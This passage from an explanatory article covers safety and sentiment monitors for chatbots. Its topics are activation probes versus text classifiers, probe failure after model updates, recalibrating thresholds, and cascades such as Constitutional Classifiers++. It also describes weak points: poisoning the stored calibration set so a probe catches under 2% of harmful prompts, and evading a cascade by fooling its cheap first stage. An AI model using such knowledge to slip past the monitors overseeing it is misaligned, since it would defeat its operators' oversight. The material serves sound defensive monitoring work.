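A customer would notice a wait of this length before every reply. But a text monitor doesn't have to be a large model behind an outside service. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a safety pipeline whose early stages run on ordinary processors. In one setting, most toxic texts went on to the last stage, and the pipeline still took only about 75 milliseconds on toxic texts. A separate classifier can also run at the same time as the chatbot. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that a small classifier need not delay the first word of a reply if it checks only the prompt. If it checks the reply, it always runs at least one step behind the chatbot,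 unlike a probe.

### When the model changes

A probe is fitted to one version of one model. Duan found that fine-tuning the model often makes the probe less accurate, while quantization does little harm. Fine-tuning pushed the AUROC below 0.70 in about one case in seven, but quantization never did so in 840 cases. In a smaller check, probes on replies degraded more than probes on prompts (0.082 against 0.030), so probes that monitor output tone may be especially vulnerable.

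Duan also tested a repair that needs no new labels. The operator runs the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that turns the new activations into approximations of the old ones. The old probe then scores the converted activation:

score = probe(A × new activation)

This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, out of 216. But a repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70, so some repaired probes may still have been noticeably worse than before.

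AUROC can also stay the same while a fixed threshold produces more false positives. Suppose the scores of ordinary conversations are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. If an update raises the score of every conversation, angry or ordinary, by 1, the ranking and therefore the AUROC don't change, but the false-positive rate rises to 9.2%.

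Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this problem in public models. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate, and then replaced each model with a later version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests that mostly replaced a base model with its chat version. In nine other tests, mostly between versions or training stages of chat models, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

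In the worst case, a Mistral model, the false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1% while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. After another Mistral update, recall dropped from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUROC. A drop in recall is harder to notice than a rise in false positives because it produces fewer alarms. None of the 18 tests would have counted as a failure under Duan's criteria.

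If the operator has kept the ordinary conversations it used for calibration, it can simply run them through the new model and reset the threshold from their new scores. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target in the first nine tests. Duan's matrix repair was much less reliable. One version left the rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test, and another did so in a third to two thirds of them. An operator who repairs or retrains a probe should therefore reset its threshold afterwards.

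The stored conversations need protection, though. A 1% target allows ten of 1,000 to score above the threshold. When Shire and Kim added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to the set, they used up this allowance, and the new threshold caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. Ten furious conversations mislabelled as ordinary could weaken the bank's monitor in the same way.

Routine changes to the hardware or software are less of a concern. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that changing the batch size or numerical precision reversed fewer than one in a thousand verdicts on prompts. During replies, verdicts changed almost only where rounding differences had led the model to choose different words. The paper recommends comparing verdicts one by one after such a change, because overall accuracy hid many of the reversals.

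### Access and portability

A company that rents a closed model can't use a probe on it unless the supplier offers one. The company can still run its own small open model over the same conversations and probe that model's activations. Such a probe is really a text classifier, and the company has to pay for the extra model, but the supplier can update the closed model without changing the activations the probe uses.

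The same independence makes any text classifier easier to reuse. A bank with three chatbots from different suppliers can score customers' messages to all three with one classifier, whereas probes would need separate weights and a separate threshold for each chatbot. Text classifiers still need checks, because a new chatbot may write in a different style, which can shift the scores of its replies, and the supplier of a rented classifier may change that model too.

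Reviewers can read the text that either monitor flagged, but a text classifier's input can be exactly the text they see. They can change a word and rerun the classifier without the chatbot. To do the same with a probe, they need the right version of the model to recompute the activations, but the test is worth running when possible. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe classified a question about picking up a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and that the classification changed when they removed the word "emergency".

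### How a cascade works

A cascade uses a cheap monitor on everything and an expensive one only where it is likely to help. In the version that Kramár and colleagues use, the probe has two thresholds:

1. The probe scores each conversation while the chatbot processes it.
2. If the score is below the lower threshold, the monitor takes no action.
3. If the score is above the upper threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.
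4. If the score is in between, a text monitor reads the conversation and decides.

A simpler version has only the lower threshold and sends everything above it to the text monitor. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the cost of this as

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless conversations that reach the second stage. (Harmful ones are too rare to matter for the total.) Suppose the probe adds 0.1% to the chatbot's computation and the text monitor adds 25%.

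| Share sent to the text monitor | Total extra computation | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| All, without a probe | 25% | – |
| 40% | 10.1% | 2.5 times |
| 10% | 2.6% | 9.6 times |
| 1% | 0.35% | 71 times |

The saving depends on how few conversations the probe can pass on without missing real cases, and hardly at all on the probe's own cost. If the first stage passes on 95% of angry conversations and the second catches 90% of those, the simpler cascade catches 85.5%, and no improvement to the second stage can bring it above 95%.

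In the earlier example of a million conversations, the probe caught 500 of 1,000 true cases and raised 9,900 false alarms. If a text monitor then checked these 10,400 conversations, confirmed 90% of the true cases and dismissed 90% of the false alarms, reviewers would get 450 true cases and 990 false alarms. Precision would rise from 4.8% to 31%, and the monitoring would use about 0.36% as much computation as the chatbot. The 90% figures are assumptions, and the bank would have to measure them on conversations that the probe had flagged, because the text monitor may well misclassify the same messages as the probe.

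The bank would also do better to lower the probe's threshold, so that more of the other 500 cases reach the text monitor. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, but it did much better at 20% to 40%. Rates this high are acceptable in a first stage because a false alarm there only uses extra computation. The bank's limit on false alarms then applies to the final verdict, so the bank should calibrate the cascade as a whole.

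### Results from cascades

McKenzie and colleagues built a cascade that sent the conversations with probe scores closest to the median to a text monitor and averaged the two scores. When the monitor was a fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters, running it on 40% of the conversations in the cascade worked as well as running it alone on all of them. Across several text monitors, cascades typically matched a monitor's accuracy with a half to a third of the computation. They did not beat the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, but came close with much less computation.

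The bank should not copy the median rule, however. Half of the conversations in those tests were high-stakes, so the median was near the boundary between the two classes. In real traffic, perhaps one conversation in a thousand is a true case, so the median conversation is an ordinary one. The rule would send routine messages to the text monitor instead of the doubtful cases near the alarm threshold.

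In Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' experiments, a cascade with a moving-average probe or a retrained layer as its first stage cut the cost by more than 90% with little loss of accuracy. Some cascades did slightly better than the expensive classifier alone, probably because the first stage removed some of that classifier's false positives. But anyone who fools the first stage also avoids the second. This is less of a problem when monitoring for anger in customers, who rarely try to hide it, than when monitoring for people seeking dangerous information.

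Two accounts from 2026 describe systems built for real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first built a cascade of two text classifiers to protect Claude against requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per request, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than their earlier single classifier, but a factor of three came from a more efficient second stage.

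They then replaced the first stage with a linear probe and used a probe and a text classifier together in the second. This version needed 1/8 as much compute as the cascade without probes and about 1/40 as much as the single classifier. In a trial, it flagged 0.05% of production traffic, whereas an older Anthropic system had refused 0.38%.

Google used Kramár and colleagues' findings when it added probes for cyberattack requests to Gemini. In their tests, a cascade in which a probe passed some prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when the cascade sent somewhat more prompts to Flash. That share was 8% according to the main text, which would make the cascade about 12 times cheaper than Flash alone, or about 3% according to an appendix, which would make it about 33 times cheaper. The error bars are wide,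 so the lower cost is much better established than the improvement in accuracy.

Both parts of a cascade can also be probes. Oldfield and colleagues start with a linear probe and stop if its probability is close enough to 0 or 1. Otherwise they add products of two activation entries, then of three, and so on, until the probability is close enough or no terms remain. This was about as accurate as always using every term, and on average it took only slightly more computation than the linear probe alone. It suits an operator who can't accept the delay of a second language model, but all the stages use the same activations, so they probably make some of the same mistakes.

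A cascade can also be built without access to activations, and *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* shows a mistake to avoid when setting one up. Its middle stage sent texts to the next stage if their scores were within a set margin of the decision threshold. For most kinds of text, widening this margin from 0.05 to 0.15 barely changed F1. But the threshold for toxic texts was only 0.15, so the wider margin included scores close to zero, and most texts went on to the slowest stage.

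### Choosing a monitor

The table combines these costs with the earlier evidence on accuracy. Little of that evidence concerns sentiment, so each entry is only a suggestion for which monitor a company should test first on its own conversations.

| Model | Labels | Use | Monitor to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside supplier | Few | Later review | Prompted language model |
| Outside supplier | Few | Live blocking | Small, fast prompted model |
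| Outside supplier | Many | Either | Fine-tuned encoder or small language model |
| Own | Few | Later review | Prompted language model, with a simple probe in front if traffic is heavy |
| Own | Few | Live blocking | Simple probe, with a prompted model for uncertain cases |
| Own | Many | Later review | Fine-tuned text classifier, with a probe in front if traffic is heavy |
| Own | Many | Live blocking | Probe on every token, with a fine-tuned text classifier for uncertain cases |
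| Own, often fine-tuned | Either | Either | Text classifier, unless someone will recheck the probe after every update |
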